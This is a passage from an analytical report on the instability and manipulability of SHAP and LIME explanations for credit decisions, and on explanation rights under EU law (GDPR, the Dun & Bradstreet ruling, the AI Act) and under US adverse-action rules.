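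*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found almost the reverse. The study recoded numerical inputs into ranges, as a scorecard does with age or income, without changing the model's accuracy. The sizes of SHAP's attributions changed by up to 59 times the method's sampling noise, but the rankings barely changed and the top three inputs stayed the same throughout. The two studies tested different kinds of change, so both can be right. Together they are a reason to distrust any single figure for an explanation's stability, and to be especially careful with statements such as "income accounted for 30 percent of the decision".

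In the tests reported in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), SHAP separated more important inputs from less important ones more reliably than competing methods did. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) used data on credit-card defaults in Taiwan and found that the strongest and weakest predictors tended to keep their SHAP rank from one model to another, though the ranks of some others changed a lot. The study advises caution about citing an unstable input in a refusal notice, even if it ranks near the top. The evidence is fairly reassuring for a strong predictor such as a recent default, but less so for predictors in the middle of the list, which often supply the second and third reasons for a refusal and whose ranks depend more on which model is used.

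Correlated inputs make this worse. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them by overall importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if it reflects the model, stable if it survives retraining, and complete if it puts every pair of inputs in order. When two inputs carry much the same information, training can produce equally good models that rely on them in opposite orders. The ranking must then change from one model to the other, misrepresent one of them, or leave the two inputs tied.

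In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68 percent showed unstable rankings. On a breast-cancer dataset, two nearly interchangeable measurements of a tumour swapped places in 48 percent of comparisons between retrained models, about what chance would produce. A control experiment separated the effect of retraining from sampling noise. Rerunning SHAP on one fixed neural network left 11 percent of pairs of inputs unstable, and a larger background sample cut this to 4 percent. Retraining the network left 87 percent unstable. More computing can therefore remove most of the instability caused by sampling, but it does little about the instability caused by retraining.

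As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training many models, averaging their SHAP values and reporting ties as ties. They recommend at least 25 models and report a flip rate below 1 percent, but that figure comes from artificial data. For the two tumour measurements, averages over 25 models still flipped about 30 percent of the time. They report no flips with 50 models, but they had only 50 to draw on, so only one average was possible.

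They also argue that a lender's stated reasons for a refusal can depend on chance in training. This goes somewhat further than the theorem, which is about average importance across many cases. Lenders also don't retrain their models between applicants, but they do replace them from time to time, so an applicant who fixes the stated problem and reapplies may be assessed by a new model.

### What an attribution cannot predict

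Even a stable score is not enough if people draw the wrong conclusions from it. A refused applicant who reads that her income counted heavily against her will probably conclude that a somewhat higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this inference can be no better than guessing.

Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output over the reference data. (Caraker and colleagues use the word differently.) A method is *linear* if each input's attribution depends only on that input's own effect whenever the model is a sum of separate effects. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, one of the gradient-based methods in the disagreement study. Many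 people regard these properties as SHAP's main advantage.

The failure is easiest to explain with a single input. Suppose a model predicts default from income alone and gives an applicant a risk of 0.34 when the average is 0.10. Completeness fixes income's attribution at the difference, 0.24. But whether another $1,000 a year would raise or lower her risk depends on the model's slope near her income, which that calculation doesn't use. Two models could slope in opposite directions at that point and both give income an attribution of 0.24.

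The general proof builds such pairs of models deliberately. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, there is a model that has both, because one can bend the model far away from her until the average comes out as required. It follows that anyone who uses only the attribution to decide between two hypotheses, say that more income helps or that it hurts, faces the limit

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

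Sensitivity is the rate of correct answers when one hypothesis is true, and specificity is the rate when the other is true. Each is measured on the model that gives the lowest rate. A person who ignores the attribution and flips a coin reaches the same limit.

The theorem describes a worst case, and a bank's model is not designed to make SHAP fail. It also applies only to highly flexible models, such as neural networks. For a linear model, attributions describe the behaviour correctly. The researchers therefore tested ordinary neural networks on five tabular datasets, one of them on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset, took 20 test cases, and used the attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. They checked these predictions by moving each input up and down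 and rerunning the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method beat guessing on images.

SHAP correctly divides the difference between a model's output for a person and a reference output among the input features. That division does not establish what would happen if a feature changed, which is what many readers of an attribution want to know. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly describe the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both. The theorem limits what people can infer from methods with both properties.

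Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model enough times to answer it. In one of their examples, a tester wants to know whether a 5 percent change in any of ten inputs moves the output by more than 1 percent. For models whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs catch over 90 percent of real effects with no false alarms. A computer can easily run a typical credit model that many times, but the number of runs grows very quickly when inputs have to change in combination.

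### Models built to mislead

These failures can all happen to an honest bank, but Slack and colleagues described in 2019 how a dishonest firm could mislead regulators deliberately. In their scenario, the firm wants to use a discriminatory model and must let regulators query it with explanation methods. LIME and SHAP both score altered copies of real people, and many of the copies are not very plausible, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years of credit history. The firm can therefore use a second model to detect such copies and give them non-discriminatory decisions, while still discriminating against real people. The explanation then describes the non-discriminatory behaviour.

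The researchers tested the idea on data about criminal defendants, crime in American communities and German loan applicants. Their underlying models decided entirely by race or gender. In LIME's explanations, an innocuous input ranked first for every test case in two of the datasets and for 91 percent in the third. In SHAP's, race or gender lost first place in 84 to 100 percent of cases with one innocuous input, but in only about 70 percent with two.

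The disguised models aimed at LIME made the same decisions about real people as the biased originals every time, but those aimed at SHAP matched them in only 75 to 91 percent of cases, a limitation that summaries of this work tend to leave out. A disguise designed for LIME also didn't work against SHAP, so a firm would need to guess which method the regulator will use.

*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack. A simpler check, which needs no new method, is to compare the model's decisions on real applications across groups. The disguised model must still discriminate against real people for the firm to gain anything from it, so a regulator who made this comparison would see the pattern. The attack is therefore a strong argument against using LIME or SHAP to certify that a model is fair, but a much weaker argument that the firm could escape detection.

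### Explanations from a party with an interest in the outcome

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, where the people who give and receive an explanation want the same thing, from adversarial ones, where they don't. A developer looking for a bug is in a cooperative setting. A bank that must explain a refusal to an applicant is in an adversarial one, because the applicant may use the explanation against it. The bank can choose the explanation method and its settings, the model itself, and the reference data, and can defend each choice as reasonable, so it may be able to shape the explanation in its favor without cheating.

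Their experiments give some idea of how much freedom this leaves:

- On the German loan data, an ordinary opaque model allowed more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant.
- Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a typical applicant under a tree ensemble also worked under a logistic regression.
- On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a tree ensemble agreed on 94 percent of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each.
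- In an artificial example with two groups of people, switching the reference data from one group to the whole population moved almost all of the attribution from one input to another.

In one of their illustrations, they trained one model properly on breast-cancer data, to 96 percent accuracy, and another on randomly shuffled labels, so that it learned nothing. The SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart. An applicant who receives a SHAP chart cannot tell from it whether the model is any good.

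Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision, and that post-hoc explanations in adversarial settings are "either trivial or harmful". They add that an examiner who can check the explanations can also query the model directly, and would do better to do that and ignore the explanations.

The first claim needs qualifying, because the worked example does contain a complete truth about the three problems, namely the table of eight risks. But there is no single correct way to reduce that table to one reason. Some short statements about it are false, such as that a higher income alone would have got the applicant the loan. She can catch a bank making a false statement, but not choosing whichever true statement suits it. For example, a bank that prefers not to discuss credit history can compare her with a young applicant and still give only accurate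 numbers in its letter.

The advice to query the model directly seems right, but an examiner who faces dozens of inputs still needs a way to choose which queries to run. Bordt and colleagues accept that the examiner's tests may look a lot like explanation methods, as long as the examiner, not the bank, designs and runs them. This position is easier to defend than the stronger claim that explanation methods are useless.

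In the position paper *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) argues that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model built by a different system, not the model itself. Leonelli would place a Bayesian network, an explicit diagram of factors and the probabilities that link them, between a language model and the decision, so that people can inspect the reasoning before anyone relies on it. The paper offers no experiments and leaves open how to translate free text reliably into the network's variables. Its criticism applies to LIME, which builds a substitute model, but less to exact Shapley values, which are computed from the model's own outputs and which anyone with access to the model can recompute. Even so, an applicant who proved that the Shapley value for her missed payment should be 0.100 and not 0.117 would have corrected only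 the explanation, and the bank would still refuse the loan.

### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Despite all this, SHAP comes first in the attempt by Sovrano and colleagues in April 2026 to score ten methods against the AI Act. When they average a method's marks for a provision, a property that they read as mandatory gets full weight, an optional one three-quarters, and a partial one half. They exclude methods of the wrong kind, so a method that explains only single cases cannot compete on the documentation of the whole system. The leading scores, out of 1, are:

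| Duty | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation to affected people (Article 86) | SHAP 0.80 | Anchors 0.68 | RuleSHAP 0.67 |
| Information for deployers and human oversight (Articles 13–14) | SHAP 0.84 | RuleSHAP 0.70 | Partial dependence plots 0.65 |
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | SHAP 0.76 | RuleSHAP 0.73 | Partial dependence plots 0.70 |

Anchors produces short if-then rules for single cases, RuleSHAP uses SHAP to help build a set of rules, and a partial dependence plot shows how the average output changes with one input. The same formula gives LIME a score of 0.40 on Article 86, and gives both RuleSHAP and DiCE, a counterfactual method, 0.67.

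SHAP leads because of high marks that are hard to reconcile with the research above. It gets 5 out of 5 for leaving out only irrelevant inputs, but Bilodeau and colleagues showed that an input with an attribution of zero can still affect the output. It gets 4 for stability on the grounds that its values are usually stable for a fixed model and input, but *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found that the top reasons changed even when both were fixed. Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that the highest marks for faithfulness apply to exact values and that sampling can lower those marks.

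The strangest marks are those for resisting manipulation, where SHAP gets 4 and LIME gets 1, although Slack and colleagues fooled both. SHAP was harder to fool, so some gap is justified. But if SHAP's mark were 2, the study's formula would rank it behind RuleSHAP and partial dependence plots for technical documentation, though still first for the other two duties. The researchers checked that their rankings hold when the legal weights change by up to 0.2, but that check doesn't cover the marks, which are the more doubtful part of the calculation.

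The scores only compare the ten methods with one another. SHAP may well be the best of them, and a bank that has to choose one could reasonably follow the ranking, especially if its model allows exact calculation.

### Uses that survive

Even critics see uses for these methods. Bordt and colleagues consider them useful for debugging, scientific discovery and other work in which everyone shares a goal, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. They are useful here because a developer can test what an attribution suggests, whereas a refused applicant has no copy of the model to test. If SHAP indicates that a model for reading X-rays relies on a hospital's watermark, for example, the developer can erase the watermark, run the model again and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it doesn't, the false lead has wasted only a few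 minutes.

Like a developer, a model validator has access to the model and a motive to find its faults. A shortlist of influential inputs is often enough for that work, and shortlists changed less than exact percentages when researchers recoded the inputs. The validator can also rerun SHAP several times and set aside any input that appears in only some of the shortlists, or compare the results with LIME's and investigate any disagreement.

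Another advantage of counterfactuals, even in adversarial settings, is that an inspector with access to the model can verify one with a single run. But the inspector can't verify in the same way that it was the most helpful one to send. If the bank tells the invented applicant only about her missed payment, she might prefer to hear about the other route, since she can lengthen her credit history and look for better pay but can't undo a payment she really missed.

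## The right to an explanation in European law

European Union law gives a refused applicant up to three claims to an explanation. The oldest comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations use information about identifiable people. The others come from the new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, and from the AI Act. All three set out what the applicant should learn but do not prescribe a method such as SHAP, so a firm with an opaque model has to work out how to produce a true and readable account.

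### What the GDPR provides

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the GDPR, is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Firms may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least contest the decision, give their own view and demand that a human intervene.

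Article 15, the right of access, lets people ask a *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use their data, for a copy of that data and certain facts about its use. If the controller makes decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to be told the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

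For years lawyers disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Only recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision, listing it among the safeguards a person should have. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties. Article 22(3) does, and it lists the other safeguards but leaves out the explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the omission was deliberate and that Article 15 promised only a general description of how a system works. They noted that Articles 13 and 14 use the same words for information that a firm must give when it obtains the data, before it has decided anything. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, and that a general description often would not.

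By 2024, views had shifted towards recognising the right, according to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an essay from a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values. One reason was that an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), had interpreted Article 15(1)(h) in an opinion as covering both the method behind a score and the reasons for a particular result.

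That opinion came in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it owed no explanation because it only supplied scores and the banks made the decisions. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Otherwise a borrower could be left without an explanation, because the bank would have to explain a calculation it had never seen and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

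The ruling extended Article 22 to decisions that a person makes in the end, but only if the automated part plays a determining role, as AlgoSoc summarises the test. If a benefits office uses a model only to select claimants for officials to investigate properly, Article 22 probably doesn't apply, in which case neither does the right in Article 15(1)(h).

### A refused phone contract

The CJEU settled the older dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her insufficiently creditworthy. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to give her any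 more information than she already had.

D&B had already sent her a score and explained that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score indicated very good credit standing, yet the refusal was based on a profile that classed her as a bad risk for payments of €10 a month.

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that D&B had broken the GDPR. The decision became final, but D&B sent CK nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, rejected her application because it thought the company had done enough. CK challenged that too, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what D&B would have to hand over. The expert's minimum was demanding:

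- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value D&B had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different answers earn the same value

For a points scorecard, this would be the full table with the applicant's own points marked. The expert also wanted a list of the scores D&B had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the account was accurate. The Vienna court thought such a check essential because, without one, any firm could send incorrect information and the right would be useless. In February 2022 the court asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

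### What the explanation must contain

On 27 February 2025 the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it produced. The court began with the word "meaningful", which is closer to "useful" or "relevant" in some language versions and to "important" in others. It treated these senses as complementary.

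The CJEU found a right to an explanation in Article 15. Its main argument was that people can't effectively contest a decision, or give their view of it, unless they understand the reasons for it, so the information they get under Article 15 has to be good enough to support their rights under Article 22. The court also cited recital 71. The sceptics may still have been right that Article 22 itself contains no right to an explanation.

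The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The word "actually" in effect makes it a legal requirement that the explanation be faithful to how the model reached its result. A clear letter attributing an applicant's low score to her income would fail if the model had lowered the score for spelling mistakes. The explanation must also be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, so a faithful account would still fail if she couldn't understand it.

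The CJEU ruled that a controller can't comply by just sending a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. A bank could not meet this duty by posting the weights of a neural network or every comparison in a tree ensemble. The court also said that a model's complexity does not relieve the controller of its duty to explain.

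A bank that uses a points scorecard can meet all these demands with one sheet of paper. The demands conflict when the model is opaque, because the bank has to shorten the full account and different methods of shortening it give different reasons. The CJEU did not say how a bank should choose a method.

The CJEU's one suggestion was that, for a credit profile like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation and has the same weakness. If several changes would have reversed the decision, a lender could comply by mentioning only the one that suits it. The legal experts who took part in the explanation dialogues thought counterfactuals poorly suited to checking whether a decision was lawful, which is one of the purposes the CJEU assigns to the right of access.

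Telling CK whether different data would have changed her result might have been quite revealing, since the factors on the expert's list included her sex and address. If D&B had to admit that a man at the same address would have passed, she could not use that information to change her result, but she might have the beginnings of a discrimination claim. A useful order from a national court would therefore specify which data to vary rather than leave the choice to the firm.

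The judgment is less helpful on how to verify an explanation. The CJEU noted that CK could use the general right of access to check her personal data and obtain the real profile, because data that a controller generates about someone is also personal data. D&B would then have to explain why the profile differed from the score it had sent her. This deals with the contradiction in her case but gives other applicants no direct way to check whether a plausible and consistent explanation is true. The CJEU also left open whether the explanation must include a justification, which Górski favours, since a controller could describe the "procedure and principles" of a calculation without defending it.

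### Trade secrets

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known in the relevant trade, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula could easily qualify. According to the GDPR's recitals, access should not harm other people's rights, including trade secrets, but protecting those rights should not result in "a refusal to provide all information".

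Paragraph 4(6) of Austria's data protection act went further, denying access as a general rule wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret of the controller or a third party. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because the competing rights have to be weighed case by case and a member state can't fix the outcome in advance.

A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data cannot decide for itself what to withhold. It must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and can order full or partial disclosure to the affected person. The same procedure applies to the list of other people's scores that the Vienna expert wanted.

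This also partly solves the verification problem, because an authority or judge with the formula can compare it with the explanation, even if the applicant never sees the formula. They would need the skill to do so, or an expert like the one in Vienna. But the procedure starts only if the firm claims secrecy. If the firm instead sends a short, false explanation, the applicant needs some reason to suspect it before she complains. CK had an obvious reason, because her score contradicted the refusal.

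Having to explain a decision may threaten a firm's trade secrets less than the firm expected. An applicant has no right to demand the formula as her explanation, and a few sentences about which of her data affected the decision, and how, will seldom let a competitor rebuild the model. A firm that refuses even this short explanation will have trouble justifying the refusal by citing secrecy.

The burden of using the right is harder to reduce. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment. The judgment did not end her case, because the national court still has to decide the dispute, as the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) notes. The same interpretation binds other national courts, so the next applicant should at least start from a better position.

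### Two newer rights

The Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Article 18(8) applies when a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The borrower can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The borrower can also give their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

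Under the GDPR, a bank can argue that a loan officer made the decision and the score was only one consideration. That argument doesn't help under the Directive, because the word "involves" covers a score that merely contributes to the assessment. The borrower also deals with the lender, which can change the result, rather than with a credit agency, which can't. But the Directive's right would not have helped CK, because a monthly phone contract is not normally consumer credit and D&B was not a lender.

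Article 86 of the AI Act covers many more kinds of decision. According to AlgoSoc, the Commission's original proposal contained no right to an explanation because the Commission trusted testing, risk management and human oversight to prevent most harm. Consumer groups pressed for one. The final text, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, lets the affected person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

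| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score that plays a determining role | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with legal or similar effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
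| **Duty-holder** | The controller, which may be a credit agency | The lender | The deployer |
| **Content** | The procedure and principles actually applied, in concise and intelligible form | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| **Exceptions** | An authority or court may limit disclosure to protect trade secrets or other people's data; laws may add proportionate restrictions | Mortgages, most loans above €100,000 and other credit outside the Directive | Critical infrastructure; exceptions in EU or national law; cases where other EU law already provides the right |

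Under the last exception, Article 86(3), the article applies "only to the extent that" EU law does not already provide the right elsewhere. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), reads this as all or nothing, so that Article 86 does not apply whenever the GDPR right does. The words "to the extent" could also support a more generous reading. If the GDPR entitles an applicant to the logic of the score but not to an explanation of what the loan officer did with it, Article 86 might provide that explanation.

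On either reading, Article 86 will add little for ordinary borrowers, who already have the other two rights. It will be more useful to job applicants. Suppose an employer's system ranks 400 CVs, and a recruiter reads the top 40 carefully and chooses five people to interview. Someone ranked 30th probably can't use the GDPR right, because the recruiter made the decision, and the Consumer Credit Directive doesn't cover recruitment. But the recruiter acted partly on the system's output, so Article 86 would apply. AlgoSoc also gives the examples of public benefits and of systems that manage workers using non-personal data, which the GDPR doesn't cover.

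AlgoSoc worries that deployers could avoid the duty to explain through the exemptions in Article 6(3) of the Act. These cover systems in the listed areas that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. The concern is reasonable, but under Article 6(3) a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, and credit scoring and CV ranking would nearly always involve profiling.

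It is also uncertain how much a deployer must reveal under Article 86. BEUC wants the explanation to let consumers spot breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so that they can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. It argues that the CJEU's reasoning in CK's case carries over, partly because both laws use the same wording. But the wording is only similar, since the GDPR gives a right to meaningful information about the logic involved, while Article 86 gives a right to meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC's argument from purpose is better, because a right to complain is little use to someone who can't tell whether anything went wrong. Even so, it is a stretch to read "the main elements of the decision" as covering whether the provider validated its training data. BEUC itself asks for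 official guidelines, and wants them to encourage deployers to explain adverse decisions without waiting for a request.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus, which had come into force on 27 July, kept that general date but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *Digital Omnibus AI*, from the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, specifies that the new date concerns Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and warns that firms that assume a blanket postponement may overlook duties that already apply.

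Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies, not in Chapter III. The European Commission's version of the text, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, shows no amendment to it. As the Act is written, affected people have therefore had this right since August. A deployer could hardly argue that the legislators overlooked the article's timing entirely, since they were amending the Act and changed dates elsewhere in it.

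There is nevertheless a good argument that the right in Article 86 has no effect for now. It covers decisions based on a "high-risk AI system", and the rules that make a system high-risk are in Article 6, which is postponed with the rest of Section 1 of Chapter III. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, so nobody needs Article 6 to tell that a credit scoring system is on it.

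The second argument, which rests on Article 111(2), is harder to answer. Systems already on the market before the new date in December 2027 generally come under the high-risk obligations only if their design changes significantly from that date onwards, as SRD Rechtsanwälte explain. Article 111(2) limits how the whole Regulation, not only Chapter III, applies to operators of these systems. Every system now in use is on the market before that date, so if Article 111(2) covers Article 86, no deployer owes anyone an explanation under Article 86 today.

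Neither the law firm's guide nor the timeline states a position on Article 86, which leaves a gap in the guidance. Most likely, the right formally applies but nobody can enforce it before December 2027. By the same argument, a bank or employer that keeps an old system without significantly redesigning it might stay outside Article 86 indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities do have a deadline, which the Future of Privacy Forum puts in August 2030.

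AlgoSoc suggested in 2024 that affected people might find it easier to ask a national court for a system's technical documentation, logs and instructions than to rely on Article 86. The duties to produce those records are in Chapter III, which is delayed, so for now a deployer may not have them. Borrowers lose little from the delay, but the applicant ranked 30th has no clear claim under any of the three laws until at least the end of 2027.

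### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The GDPR itself may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with exceptions. The proposal would have replaced that right with a statement that firms may make such decisions under certain conditions. It would also have widened the contract exception, so that a firm could rely on it even if a human could have made the decision just as well.

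The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament must both agree to the change. The Council's first draft, in early 2026, deleted the proposed rewrite of Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* and recommended against reopening the article.

The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of 21 May 2026, contains a new version of Article 22. It restores the right not to be subject to an automated decision but appears to keep the wider contract exception. According to the accompanying recital, the possibility of a human decision "does not prevent" the controller from automating. Where several automated methods would work equally well, the controller should use the least intrusive one.

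Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, over the opposition of Germany, Austria and Estonia (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The public debate has mostly been about other parts of the package. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White), for example, covers the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22. The May text is therefore a reasonable guide to what the Council wants on automated decisions, though the October version may differ. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations can start only after that.

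If the May wording became law, people would find it harder to object to automation as such. A bank could refuse loans by machine because this is part of making contracts, without having to show that loan officers couldn't do the work. The right to an explanation would remain, since Article 15(1)(h) applies to automated decisions whether or not an exception allows them. It might cover more decisions than it does now, because more firms would automate fully.

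A separate amendment could damage that right more. Article 12(5) already lets controllers refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Council of the EU's May text would also let them refuse access requests made with an abusive intention, which they would have to demonstrate. Its examples include a person who provokes a refusal in order to claim compensation and, it appears, one who uses the right intending to adversely affect a judicial procedure. The October position also makes refusal easier, but Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that the Council's press release leaves open by how much.

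EDRi wants the law to state that a request is not abusive merely because it is broad, exploratory or meant to check whether the processing is lawful. Something like this seems necessary, since applicants who suspect discrimination will often ask for an explanation because they are considering going to court, and a bank with something to hide has an incentive to call such requests abusive.

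## Stating the reasons for a refusal in American law

In the United States, a lender that turns down an application must either send the applicant its reasons or explain how to get them. Applicants do not have to justify their motives for asking. This duty is older than the European rights but much narrower. The applicant receives a short list of the factors that counted most against them, but no explanation of the system that weighed those factors.

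### What the lender must send

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex, religion and age. Since 1976 it has also required lenders to give reasons for an *adverse action*, which includes refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The reasons it gives must be specific and include the "principal" ones. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or a failing score.

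The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It doesn't set a number of reasons, though the Bureau thinks giving more than four is unlikely to help. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the letter must give "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan.

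The lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. If a scorecard favored people who applied before noon, the lender could lawfully give "time of application" as a reason without explaining that applying later had counted against the applicant.

The rules also cover decisions that combine a score with human judgment. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and a loan officer then refused them, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the applicant's score was too low for automatic approval but too high for automatic refusal, the reasons must come from both the score and what the officer reviewed. A lender therefore can't avoid giving reasons by arguing that a person made the final decision, as it might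 under the GDPR.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds a separate duty for anyone who takes adverse action because of a credit report, including employers, landlords and insurers. If they used a credit score, they must disclose it along with up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about the person. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023) notes that the statute requires these factors to be listed in order of importance. Sending them doesn't satisfy ECOA, because they explain the credit bureau's score, not the lender's decision.

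The requirement to give reasons is partly meant to prevent discrimination. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) quotes a federal appeals court's view that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be discouraged from discriminating. Congress also wanted borrowers to learn how to improve their credit and to be able to correct a lender who had acted on wrong information.

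### From points to reasons

Lenders usually keep a list of standard phrases, called *reason codes*, and match them to the factors in the model. They then need a rule for deciding which factors were principal.

Take the applicant from the earlier scorecard, this time with one late payment. They score 175 and the cut-off is 210. The CFPB accepts two ways of choosing the reasons. The bank can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the cut-off, or with the average for all applicants. Either way, it lists the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. With invented averages, the comparison might look like this:

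| Characteristic | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 25 | 27 | 2 | 35 | 10 |
| Debt payments as share of income | 55 | 38 | none | 38 | none |
| Late payments | 35 | 68 | 33 | 66 | 31 |
| Savings | 20 | 21 | 1 | 28 | 8 |
| Credit bureau score | 40 | 57 | 17 | 47 | 7 |
| **Total** | **175** | **211** | | **214** | |

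If the bank gives two reasons, late payments are one of them under either comparison. The other is the credit bureau score when the applicant is compared with people who just passed, and time in the job when the applicant is compared with all applicants. Three years in a job is short compared with most people who apply to this bank, but normal among those who barely qualified. A letter with four reasons would list the same four factors under either comparison, although one of them might have lowered the applicant's score by only a single point.

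The comparison with people who just passed seems more useful to the applicant, because those people got the loan. But the bank may use the other comparison, or any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either. This test is loose, because the two approved methods can produce different results.

A reason such as "credit bureau score" is accurate, but the applicant learns little more from it than from hearing that their total score was too low. The FCRA list helps because it contains the factors behind the bureau score, but the applicant then has two lists from two models and has to work out how they fit together.

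### Reasons from an opaque model

An opaque model has no rows of points, so the bank needs another way to measure how much each factor mattered. One option is the Shapley procedure described earlier, which compares the applicant with a reference group and lists the factors with the largest shares of the difference in risk.

There is a good argument for using Shapley values here, because on a scorecard they give exactly the same answer as the official methods. A scorecard adds up its rows, so the effect of including row j doesn't depend on which other rows the calculation already includes:

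v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) = (applicant's points on row j) − (reference group's average points on row j)

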